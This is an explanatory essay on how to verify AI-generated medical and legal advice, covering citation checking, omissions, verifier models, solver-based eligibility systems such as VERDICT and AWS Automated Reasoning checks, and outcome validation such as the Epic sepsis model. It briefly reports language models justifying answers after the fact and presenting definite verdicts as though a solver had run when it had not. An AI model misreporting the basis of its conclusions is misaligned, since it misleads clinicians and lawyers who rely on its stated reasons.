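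A source can also match a system's answer exactly and still be weak or out of date. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues asked a legal research tool, Lexis+ AI, about abortion law. Its answer gave the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The linked case was real, had not been overturned and did describe *Casey*, so a checker who compared it with the answer would have found a match.

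A claim traced to a web page may still be unreliable because of who wrote the page. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) scores the credibility of sources separately from whether they support the answer, partly because propagandists publish material to influence what AI systems retrieve. An assistant that quotes propaganda accurately would score well on support but badly on credibility.

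The 78-year-old's blood test is out of date in a less obvious way. The laboratory report gives her creatinine as 1.1 mg/dL, so it supports the claim that her creatinine was 1.1 eight months ago. If the system writes that her creatinine *is* 1.1, it can cite the same report, but the report cannot establish her level today. A judge that only matches numbers would pass both claims. A careful checker would add the date to the claim and ask whether anything has happened since the test that could have changed the value. If it has, she needs a new blood test, because no citation can supply her current level.

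Even a sound, current source may not apply to the case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal authority supports a claim only if it fits the jurisdiction, date, court and stage of proceedings. A Texas ruling may state a rule clearly and still not be an authority in Ohio. In medicine, *When fluency outpaces provenance* raises similar questions about a study's design, age and population. If the trials behind a guideline excluded people over 75, it may be weak evidence for an older patient's dose.

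Researchers disagree about whether an answer fails when it accurately reports an inapplicable source. Magesh and colleagues call such an answer misgrounded. Computer scientists usually call it grounded, because they ask only whether it follows the documents the system was given. A vendor can therefore advertise answers as grounded in the computer scientists' sense to lawyers who think the word means that the cited sources also apply.

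Magesh and colleagues used the stricter meaning to test three commercial tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. They set their 202 questions in advance and counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or if a cited source did not support it. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. About a third of the questions concerned overturned cases, regional differences or new developments, so routine work might produce fewer errors.

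The products have also changed since then, so beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about the results. It also describes a case from April 2026 in which a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that AI output still needs checking even when the tool retrieves from a professional database.

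Finally, a conclusion may not follow from its claims even when each claim is supported by its source. Suppose the label allows the full dose above a clearance of 50, the full dose worked better in a trial, and the woman took the drug safely two years ago. Even if all three claims are cited correctly, they don't show that she should take the full dose now, because none of them establishes her present clearance. Ashoo considers this the hardest part of verification for a busy physician, who can follow a citation quickly but rarely has time to work out whether several studies together justify the advice.

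### Citations added afterwards

A model can choose its sources before or after it reaches an answer. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* compares three methods for answering questions from hospital notes. In the first, the model cites sentences as it writes. In the second, it writes the answer and then adds citations. In the third, it answers using only sentences specified in advance.

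Whether a model finds its sources before or after writing makes no difference for a single claim, since the drug's label either supports the claim or doesn't. But the order can matter a great deal for a whole recommendation. A model that looks for sources after settling on the full dose will search for pages that agree with what it wrote. It might never find a study of harm in older patients, because no sentence in the answer would cite it. Every citation could then be accurate, with precision and recall both at 100%, even though the search was completely one-sided.

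A reviewer needs to see what the system searched for, what it found but did not use, and what it cited. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* includes in its standard a requirement that users can inspect the retrieval, so a list of references at the end of an answer is not enough to meet it.

### Right answers without a supporting passage

Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, examined how often the documents being assessed support correct medical judgements about them. They asked GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 to assess the risk of bias in 97 clinical trials, meaning the risk that flaws in how researchers ran or reported a trial had distorted its result. Human reviewers had already assessed the trials, which all came from one mental health programme review by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence.

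Each model answered a fixed set of questions about a trial, such as how it assigned patients to treatments, and explained each answer. A search program then divided the trial report into overlapping chunks of 1,400 characters and selected the five that best matched the wording of the question, answer and explanation. GPT-5 read those five chunks and gave one of four verdicts: supported, contradicted, not found or out of scope. It also had to quote the text behind its verdict.

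Only 60% to 65% of the answers had support, depending on the model. Yet when the answers were reduced to two categories, Liang and colleagues summarise the models' agreement with the human reviewers as 90% to 98%, though their detailed results show about 78% to 83% for two of the five areas of bias. The gap was widest for the overall verdict on each trial, where GPT-5 matched the human reviewers every time but the judge found support for only about 63% of those verdicts.

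Ashoo cites this study while warning that an answer can be wrong even when every citation is correct. The study's finding is closer to the reverse, since many answers were right even though the judge found no passage to support them.

That does not mean the models made up a third of their answers. The judge received only five chunks of each report, and support had risen steadily as the researchers increased the number from one to three to five, so more text might have raised it further. For some questions, the correct answer is that the report gives no information, which is hard to prove with a quotation. GPT-5 was the only judge in the main results, and some of the answers it judged were its own. When GPT-3.5 judged instead, it labeled many more answers out of scope. These limitations make the size of the gap less certain than the finding that a correct verdict can lack a traceable basis.

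Support and accuracy did sometimes move together. When Liang and colleagues had GPT-5 produce its assessments with minimal reasoning, support fell from 65.5% to 55.9% and accuracy from 89.5% to 77.7%. The whole check took between 50 and 158 seconds per trial, which is little time for a team preparing a guideline.

### A second model as auditor

Some developers build in a second model that audits the evidence before anyone sees the answer. Huang, Gui and colleagues did this for echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart, in *Evidence-Based Actor-Verifier Reasoning for Echocardiographic Agents* (2026). They suspect that general-purpose models often settle on an answer first and then write text to justify it.

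In the EchoTrust system, one model (the actor) analyzes a video, lists its evidence and answers a multiple-choice question. Another (the verifier) examines the same video and checks whether that evidence supports the answer. If the support seems inadequate, a third model answers the question again using the verifier's criticism, and the system adopts the new answer only if it is better supported on a second check. In one example, the actor answered that there was no fluid around the heart, the verifier reported a small amount, and the third model changed the answer to the correct one.

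On 100 test questions, the actor alone got 62% right and the full system 76%. The system changed 27 answers, of which 20 went from wrong to right, 6 from right to wrong, and 1 from one wrong answer to another. That is a useful gain, though with so few questions its true size is uncertain. A clinic would also want to know what kind of errors the six new ones were, because the actor had answered those questions correctly before the audit.

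The verifier's own reasoning was not always sound. In another published example, the actor rated a patient's pulmonary hypertension as mild. The verifier correctly reported that it was moderate, but recorded this finding as supporting the actor's answer. The system still reached the right answer, but anyone who relied on the verifier's label would have missed the contradiction.

All three models are also adaptations of a single underlying model. Huang and colleagues trained them separately for their roles, but if that model can't detect something in a blurred video, the verifier will probably miss it too. The evidence here consists of the models' own descriptions of a video, so a cardiologist has to watch the video to check it. A second model is more useful when it must cite something that a person can examine independently, such as a sentence in a trial report.

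### When every claim checks out

The main objection to this view is that a recommendation can be bad advice even when every claim in it passes a check, because the system may have combined the evidence wrongly or left some of it out.

Errors seem to be concentrated where systems combine material. Hirsch and colleagues traced mistakes through three research systems in which several AI components pass notes to one another. Components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled sentences. In one of the systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that summarised all the documents from a search at once made mistakes in 62.0%. The component that assembled AI-Q's final reports introduced 84.7% of the errors in them. About 31% of that component's errors were claims its inputs did not support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations.

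Part of this problem can be fixed. When Hirsch and colleagues instructed the assembling component to avoid uncited information and gave it original excerpts instead of rewritten notes, citation recall rose by 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7. But both metrics assess one sentence at a time, so they can reveal that a sentence misreports two studies, but not that the two studies together fail to justify the advice.

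One way to examine the whole argument is to compare it with an expert's. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, specialists recorded which steps a medical question required and how many of them the model's explanation contained. If the dosing decision needs five steps and the explanation leaves out the calculation of clearance, it scores four out of five even if every sentence in it is true. The researchers then had a language model compare explanations with reasoning that experts had written out. This works for exam questions, where experts can prepare their reasoning in advance, but a doctor with a new patient would have to work through the case to have anything to compare with. Deriving the decision from explicit rules can also expose a missing step.

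Finding omissions requires checking in the opposite direction, from the evidence to the answer. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors compare 450 AI-written notes with the consultation transcripts in both directions. Two doctors reviewed each sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained something the transcript did not support, while 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts contained something the notes should have included but left out.

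These percentages have different bases, so the counts are a better comparison. Among errors serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment, the doctors found 84 unsupported sentences and 286 omissions. Tracing each sentence of the notes to its source would have caught all of the unsupported sentences but none of the omissions.

Other researchers measure omissions directly. *Beyond Precision* (2026) counts how many of the facts that belong in an answer appear there, and gives important facts more weight. Suppose four facts bear on the woman's dose. Her recent vomiting counts for 5 points, the label's limit for 3, and her age and weight for 1 each. An answer that omits only the vomiting covers three of the four facts, or 75%, but only 5 of the 10 points, or 50%. The weighted score is closer to how a doctor would see the omission, though somebody has to choose the weights. *Entity-centric evaluation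 of large language model responses for medical question-answering tasks* similarly argues that evaluators should ask whether an answer considered relevant details about the patient, such as other illnesses and how long symptoms have lasted. For legal work, *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) presents a method for showing possible omissions and unsupported claims to the person reviewing a summary of sworn testimony.

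All these methods need a list of what the answer should contain. A transcript or a deposition more or less provides one, because everything relevant to the summary is in the document. A patient's record is a reasonable start for a dosing decision, and a reviewer who reads all of it may find a fall or a drug interaction that the system left out. But the most important evidence may be a trial the search did not retrieve, or a week of vomiting the patient has mentioned only to her doctor.

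## The view that the decision should be derived from explicit rules

People who hold this view want a language model to do the reading and a separate program to make the decision by applying written rules to recorded facts. The rules provide a list of the facts a decision needs, which source-checking lacks. For example, nobody can apply the drug label's limit to the 78-year-old without knowing her clearance, so a program that follows the rule has to stop or record what it assumed.

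When a program derives its decision from explicit rules, anyone who has the same rules and facts can rerun the derivation. Because the derivation produced the decision, a doctor does not have to wonder whether the stated reasons are the real ones, as they would with a model's free-text reasoning. Two patients with the same recorded facts get the same answer. A patient whom the program turns down can find out which rule and which fact excluded her, and can dispute either.

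*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of combining language models with formal solvers, argues that even a capable language model will sometimes accept a wrong argument when it judges reasoning, so its approval shows only that an argument is probably correct. If the last check is instead a program that accepts only valid steps, it will reject any invalid step the model proposes.

### What a constraint solver does

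A constraint solver takes a list of conditions and looks for values that make all of them true at once. It either returns such values or proves that none exist. The solvers in this section handle conditions that mix logic with numbers, a problem called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). Microsoft's Z3 is a widely used SMT solver.

To test whether the rules forbid an action, the solver adds a statement allowing it to the list. Suppose the list contains "the full dose requires a clearance above 50" and "her clearance is 44". Adding "she may have the full dose" makes the list impossible to satisfy, so the rules forbid the full dose. If the list doesn't state her clearance, the solver can satisfy it whether the added statement is true or false, so the rules don't determine whether she may have the full dose.

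Solvers are most useful when rules interact in ways that people miss. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes an invented park with a $50 entry fee, a low-season price, a discount for seniors, a processing fee and a tax. Visitors can also buy credits for 60 cents each and spend each one as a dollar, but using credits reduces the discount. A chatbot wrongly tells a senior with $35.40 that this is not enough to enter in low season. Paying in cash would cost $35.75, but the solver found that buying 15 credits brings the total down to about $35.34. Two Claude models, both now old, had accepted the chatbot's answer.

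### From a patient's record to a decision

VERDICT, a system from September 2026, applies this approach to deciding whether patients meet the criteria for a clinical trial. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* describes how a language model first breaks the criteria into the smallest conditions that someone could check, such as an age limit or a laboratory value. The model links each condition to its source text and records how the conditions combine, since a trial may, for example, accept either of two diagnoses.

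A language model then searches the patient's record for facts relevant to those conditions. If the record shows whether a condition is met, the system marks the condition as observed. If the record lacks this information, a written policy may supply a value, for example by treating an unmentioned disease as absent, and the system marks the condition as filled in. If no policy supplies a value, the condition stays unresolved.

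Suppose the 78-year-old applies to join a trial with three conditions:

| The trial requires | Her record | Status | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 65 or over | Gives her age as 78 | Observed | Yes |
| No blood thinners | Mentions none | Filled in (policy: an unmentioned drug counts as not taken) | Yes |
| Clearance above 50, tested in the past month | Has no recent test | Unresolved | Unknown |

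A solver checks whether all three requirements can hold together, given the facts in the system. They can if her clearance turns out to be above 50, so VERDICT labels her eligible, which means only that no known fact rules her out.

Another solver finds the assumptions and the pivotal conditions. It treats the trial's requirements as fixed and looks for the fewest changes to the patient's facts that would satisfy them all. For this woman, it lists one assumption, that her clearance is above 50. If a new test then puts her clearance at 44, she becomes ineligible, and the smallest repair is to change her clearance. If she has also started a blood thinner, the solver lists both conditions. It counts all changes equally, regardless of difficulty, so stopping a drug counts the same as being ten years younger.

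For an eligible patient, the solver searches instead for the fewest changes that would break a requirement. Changing any one of this woman's three conditions would be enough, so the solver may not return the most useful one. VERDICT's explanations therefore give the assumptions when a patient is eligible and the pivotal conditions when she is not. A language model writes these explanations but cannot change the decision.

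One published example involves a 65-year-old man with symptoms of a blood clot in the lung after a hip replacement. The trial required that the clot be confirmed by imaging. VERDICT classified him as eligible, although the only entry requirement it could confirm was that he was over 18. It listed 12 items to check at screening, including whether he had a clot at all. A rival system rejected him because his record contained no imaging. The two systems treated missing information differently, and the trial's criteria did not specify how to handle it.

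### How well VERDICT decides

VERDICT's developers compared it with systems that leave the decision to a language model. On 552 patient-trial pairs, VERDICT was right 90.2% of the time with GPT-4.1, versus 87.9% for the best of the other systems. On 363 pairs from a separate benchmark, VERDICT reached 83.8% with GPT-5-mini, while an earlier system that also used a solver reached 73%, so adding a solver does not guarantee good decisions. The patient records in both tests were synthetic and short, so real hospital notes would probably be harder.

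The answers treated as correct were uncertain. For each of the 552 pairs, the developers took a majority vote of GPT-5 under five different prompts. A clinician who judged 32 of the pairs without seeing the votes disagreed with 15 of them. The developers had deliberately chosen many difficult pairs, so the overall rate of disagreement is probably much lower. After reading the reasons behind the votes, the clinician called 10 of the 15 cases ambiguous, changed their own verdict in 4 and kept it in 1. Reading those reasons may have encouraged agreement. In the ambiguous cases, it was unclear whether missing information should disqualify a patient or be resolved at the screening visit.

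The way VERDICT filled in missing facts also caused 31 of its 59 disagreements with the official answers on the 363 pairs, while mistranslated text caused only 10. Logic cannot settle what to conclude when a record omits a fact, so a hospital has to choose a policy, and its choice affects who gets into trials. *Accountable AI* warns that a strict policy disadvantages patients with sparse records, who may have had less continuous care or poorer insurance.

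Once a hospital has chosen a policy, a solver applies it every time. Language models are less dependable, even when they can read the policy. The developers tested how often two language-model systems reached the decision that a written policy required. The systems did so in 63% to 70% of cases without seeing the policy, and in 65% to 68% with it in the prompt. Even when the developers supplied the extracted facts with the policy already applied to each condition, the figure rose only to between 71% and 81%. VERDICT follows the policy by design, if it has translated the case correctly.

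### Changing the conditions that matter

VERDICT's developers also propose a test for any system that names pivotal conditions. They call a system self-faithful if changing those conditions changes its decision, and they measure how often this happens as the flip rate. If a system names the woman's low clearance as its reason for rejecting her, but still rejects her after someone raises it in her record, her case lowers the flip rate.

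Within VERDICT's formal version of a case, the flip rate is 100% by construction. A more demanding test starts from the written record. One language model rewrote records to remove the stated reasons for rejection, another discarded faulty rewrites, and each system decided again from the new text. VERDICT changed its decision in 84.3% of cases, compared with 26.6% to 65.0% for the language-model systems.

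A stated reason may be true even if fixing the problem it names does not flip the decision. If the woman fails two requirements and the system mentions only one, meeting that one still leaves her ineligible. VERDICT has an advantage here because its solver looks for a set of changes sufficient to flip the decision. Asking a language-model system to list the changes needed for eligibility raised its flip rate only from 48.9% to 57.7%.

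Flaws in the rewrites used to test VERDICT make its lead less certain. A clinician checked 15 of them and found only 7 medically valid, and 4 of those 7 had flipped the decision. After correcting for such flaws, the developers estimated VERDICT's flip rate at 80.9%, with a plausible range of 56% to 95%, which overlaps the best language-model system's range of 65% to 82%. The experiment also covered only patients whom the systems had first rejected, so it did not test the pivotal conditions for eligible patients.

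In blind comparisons, a clinician usually found VERDICT's explanations more useful than those of two rival systems. They beat the less accurate rival's on 13 of 16 pairs and tied on the other 3, and they beat the more accurate rival's on 11 of another 16, with 2 ties and 3 losses. The clinicians who reviewed VERDICT were co-authors of the paper. On four of the pairs with the less accurate rival, that rival matched the reference answer and VERDICT did not, yet the clinician preferred VERDICT's explanation on three and called the fourth a tie. An orderly derivation can evidently appeal to an expert even when its conclusion is wrong. *Accountable AI* warns that reviewers who trust a formal derivation may look less carefully at the facts behind it.

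### Checking a chatbot against company rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a related service, Automated Reasoning checks, which tests answers that a language model has already written. VERDICT instead derives the decision itself.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a system in which a language model turns a customer's document, such as a staff handbook, into rules. One example is a rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months' service qualify for parental leave. When a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks about leave and a chatbot replies that they are eligible, several language models separately translate the exchange into facts and a claim. A solver then checks whether the claim follows from the rules, contradicts them, or depends on facts nobody mentioned. If the translations differ, the system reports that too.

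AWS warns that the translation may contain errors and that it depends heavily on how each variable's description is worded. If the description of length of service is vague, the models may not convert "2 years" into months correctly. A "valid" result covers only what the rules have variables for. In an example from AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. The claim might pass if no variable records whether a note is fake. The service reports its findings but blocks nothing, so the customer has to decide what to do with them.

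AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy". An and colleagues, who developed the service and mostly work at AWS, tested it three times on each of 563 answers about policy documents, using rules that nobody had corrected. Their main figure, 99.4%, is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. Across the three runs, the service approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrongly, and withheld approval from 962 correct ones, which means it approved only 14.9% of the correct answers.

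An ordinary language model that reasoned before judging the same answers approved 55.0% of the correct ones. Of its approvals, 7.3% were wrong, compared with 5.6% for Amazon's formal check. The formal check's approvals were thus slightly more reliable, but it approved far fewer answers. An and colleagues defend this trade-off for regulated businesses, where a wrong approval can do real harm and a person can handle the cases that the check does not approve.

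Better rules improve the results. After people spent several hours correcting the rules for an airline's refund policy, the share of correct answers approved rose from 25.0% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The test had only 62 items, and the people correcting the rules had already used some of those items.

### Translating text into logic

Both systems use a language model to translate text, and the solver's guarantee covers only the steps after translation. A separate language model audited VERDICT and rated 94.3% of 348 trial criteria fully correct. The usual errors were wrongly combined conditions and mishandled negatives. In at least 4 of 40 trials, part of a numerical range was also missing, so that "aged 18 to 65" became "at least 18". A solver could then reason correctly from the translated criterion and still admit an 80-year-old.

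Contracts are harder to translate. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same general design on real non-disclosure agreements, using five language models and Z3 but not Amazon's service. Each of 610 examples paired a contract clause with a statement, and the system had to decide whether the clause established the statement, contradicted it or left it open. Accuracy ranged from 42.1% to 74.5%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 48%. For four of the models, 6.1% to 28.7% of the translations were still unusable after three attempts at repair. Some translations added rules that the contract did not contain.

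Solvers also show how much ordinary legal reading relies on assumptions. For example, one clause allows a company to use confidential information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. This rules out purposes not stated in the agreement only if we assume that the agreement states the purpose of disclosure. When Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, 89 questions that the original labels had treated as settled became open. Two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels.

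Language models tend to make such assumptions without stating them. When the models in this study judged the formal translations themselves, they usually scored higher than the solver, with a top accuracy of 83.0%. But all five sometimes gave a definite verdict, as if they had run the solver, when the solver left the question open. They did so at rates from 15.3% to 52.5%, although the highest rate falls to 28.6% without the unusable translations. A reviewer who receives a formal-looking verdict therefore needs a record showing that the solver ran.

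Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle an open question, then having a lawyer accept or reject them. This would leave the disputed judgement to someone qualified to make it, without requiring the lawyer to write down every background assumption first.

### When the rules fall short

A perfect translation of a bad rule still leads to bad decisions, and a solver repeats the mistake for every patient with the same facts. Experts have to judge whether the rules are right. Rules can also leave out something important. If no rule covers vomiting, the 78-year-old's week of vomiting has no effect on the solver's result, even if the doctor has written it in her record.

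Rules are harder to write when a doctor has to weigh facts against one another, such as the woman's borderline clearance, her falls and the danger of too low a dose. A hospital could write a rule that assigns points to each fact and sets a cut-off, as in a risk score. The solver would apply that rule exactly, but somebody would have to justify the points. Without good evidence for them, the derivation would make a guess look more precise than it is.

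Explicit rules suit decisions whose criteria an institution has already written down, such as who can enter a clinical trial, what an insurance policy covers or how much of a drug can be given. Even then, AWS warns that documents with nested conditions or contradictory statements may not translate cleanly into rules.

### Finding the mistakes

Defenders of this view reply that people can at least inspect translation errors. A reader who sees "at least 18" beside a criterion that says "aged 18 to 65" can correct the condition and run the solver again. If a language model makes the same mistake while reaching a decision by itself, its explanation may not include the age limit.

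Formal rules also let a program search for mistakes. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that looks for different formal versions of the same requirement. If a solver finds that they are not equivalent, the requirement may be ambiguous. The system also translates a formal version into prose and back, then compares the two formal versions to detect a change of meaning.

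Amazon's service found an error of this kind in the airline's refund policy. The policy ruled out refunds for passengers who missed a flight that operated, but listed exceptions elsewhere. The translation had turned both parts into absolute rules. When An and colleagues tested a question about a passenger whom the airline had not allowed to board, the service reported a contradiction and identified the two conflicting rules. Correcting the policy also revealed questions that the airline's text did not cover, such as whether a passenger who takes a flight after a five-hour delay can still claim a refund.

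Requiring three translations to agree reduced the service's wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but the share of correct answers it approved also fell, from 28.0% to 14.9%. Comparing translations also cannot detect a misreading common to all three.

Inspecting the rules becomes less practical as their number grows. The typical trial in VERDICT's second benchmark had nine criteria, which a clinician can read quickly. When An and colleagues translated a 274-page document, they got 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. An organisation can check its rules once and reuse them, but it has to extract the facts for every patient. For the 78-year-old, the status column shows that the answer about blood thinners came from a policy, so somebody should first ask her whether she takes any.

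## The view that a track record matters more than reasons

A program that applies written rules shows how it reached its answer, but the rules may still lead to bad doses. People who hold this view care more about how often a system has been right. For the 78-year-old, they would compare the system's earlier doses for similar patients with the doses that proved correct, a check called outcome validation. A good enough record would satisfy them even if the system gave no reasons.

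Medicine has long relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons favoured radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much of the tissue around it, because they believed that taking out more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that it did not.

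Defenders of this view argue that test results are better evidence than theory where people understand causes poorly. A hospital that chooses an explainable system over a more accurate one will miss more disease. A strict demand for reasons would also rule out much of doctors' own judgement, which they often can't fully explain.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion from the weaknesses of explanations. It argues that current methods of explaining a model are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, recommends rigorous validation instead, and warns against requiring explanations for clinical use. Explanations may even hide errors. In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi cited an experiment in which people caught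 fewer obvious errors when a model showed its formula than when it showed nothing. These criticisms predate chatbots that write out their reasons, but the experiments with planted hints support a similar worry about those reasons.

### Reliabilism

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing that a bus is coming without knowing how eyes work. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this to medical AI. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that staff are justified in trusting a dose because the system gives trustworthy results most of the time.

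Defenders of this view also argue that looking inside the system would not remove the need for trust based on a track record. If a second program charts what influenced dose-AI, the doctor needs a reason to believe the chart, and a third program that checked the second would raise the same problem. This is a good argument against using one opaque program to explain another, but it has less force against a risk score like HEART, which a person can add up by hand.

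Durán and Jongsma use more than a count of right answers to judge whether a system is reliable. They accept four kinds of evidence: tests against known solutions and real data, checks that its results don't depend on some quirk of the model, a history of successes and failures in use, and expert judgement. They would add transparency as another indicator. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they say that trust comes in degrees and that other evidence could count too, such as a measure of the system's uncertainty.

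### What a sound record requires

A test should use cases that were not in the system's training data, because a system can do well on familiar cases by memorising them. They should also come from the places and populations in which the system will be used. Durán and Jongsma note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, differed between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

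Sometimes the outcomes are missing for the people who matter most. Mukundan and colleagues point out that employers mainly see the performance of applicants they hired, so a good record among employees is weak evidence about the applicants they used to reject. Similarly, a bank never learns whether the people it refused loans would have repaid.

A track record also applies only to a particular task. One well-known model correctly predicted that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they had asthma. Patients with asthma died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could safely go home would have put those patients in danger.

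Someone also has to decide what counts as correct. For the 78-year-old, a new blood test would give better evidence of whether she met the label's condition. It is harder to establish whether the full dose was the best choice, because nobody can see what would have happened to her on the reduced dose. Patients, treatments and software also change, so testing has to continue after the system is in use.

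### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record software to many US hospitals, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

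*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) put the figure at 0.63, based on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis despite sending alerts for 18% of all stays. When it sent an alert, there was a 12% chance that the patient had sepsis or would develop it during the stay.

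Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. The two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts, so Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong. But hospitals buy such a model for early warning, which Epic's figure did not measure.

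Other hospitals' results varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports results from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of the first version, and TechTarget reports an average of 0.65 from a systematic review. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

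In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, consistent with Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the original.

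Even the better model needs local testing. The cut-off score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so either site's cut-off would have worked badly at the other. At these local cut-offs, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The test also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the model gives no dependable score in the first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (2026) warns that accuracy and benefit to patients must be tested separately.

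The second version's measured performance still depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it on 198,494 hospital encounters without showing clinicians the scores, then compared the scores with three established definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, between 2,366 and 5,832 encounters counted as sepsis, and the area under the curve was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94.

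Some track records do carry over to a new hospital. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested a different model, Duke Health's Sepsis Watch, in another health system's emergency departments and found an area under the curve of 0.906 to 0.960. Nobody could have known before that test whether Duke's results would hold there.

### How little a clean record can prove

Suppose a hospital checks 300 of a system's doses and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. A system that gets 1% of doses wrong would therefore pass the test about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

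Statisticians call this 1% the 95% upper bound, meaning that any higher error rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. For n clean cases, the bound comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/n:

| Cases checked, with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test can't show that. If the hospital gives 50,000 such doses a year, an error rate of 1% would mean 500 wrong ones.

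The formula also holds only if the checker notices every error. If the checker notices only half of them, 300 apparently clean cases are consistent with an error rate of about 2%. The cases must be independent too. If the 300 doses went to only 30 patients, one wrong weight in a record could affect ten doses, so the hospital learns less from the sample than its size suggests.

### From the average to one patient

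The 78-year-old needs a system that is right about patients like her, and the record may include few of them. If 30 of the 300 patients were over 75 with borderline kidney function, a record with no errors is still consistent with an error rate of up to 10% among them. If there were only three, that upper bound rises to 63%, and the record is almost no evidence of how reliable the system is for her.

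An average can also look good because it includes easy cases. Dutta and colleagues tested the sepsis model against the definition of sepsis used to train it, and found an area under the curve of 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. The overall figure therefore partly reflects how well the model separates seriously ill patients from people well enough to go home, which is little help to a doctor on a ward.

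Even a large group of similar patients might not settle her case. Mukundan and colleagues note that a person can resemble others on every recorded feature and still differ in something nobody recorded, which for this woman could be her week of vomiting. A confidence figure for each recommendation would help only if it were calibrated and the system had the relevant facts.

Language models add another difficulty, because the same case can get different answers. In *Beyond accuracy* (November 2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics. Yorke tried eight reasonable setups, which differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning. Their accuracy against human coders' labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on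 the setup. When one MP asked about a women's refuge in financial trouble, five setups filed the question under law and crime, as the human coders had, and three filed it under social welfare.

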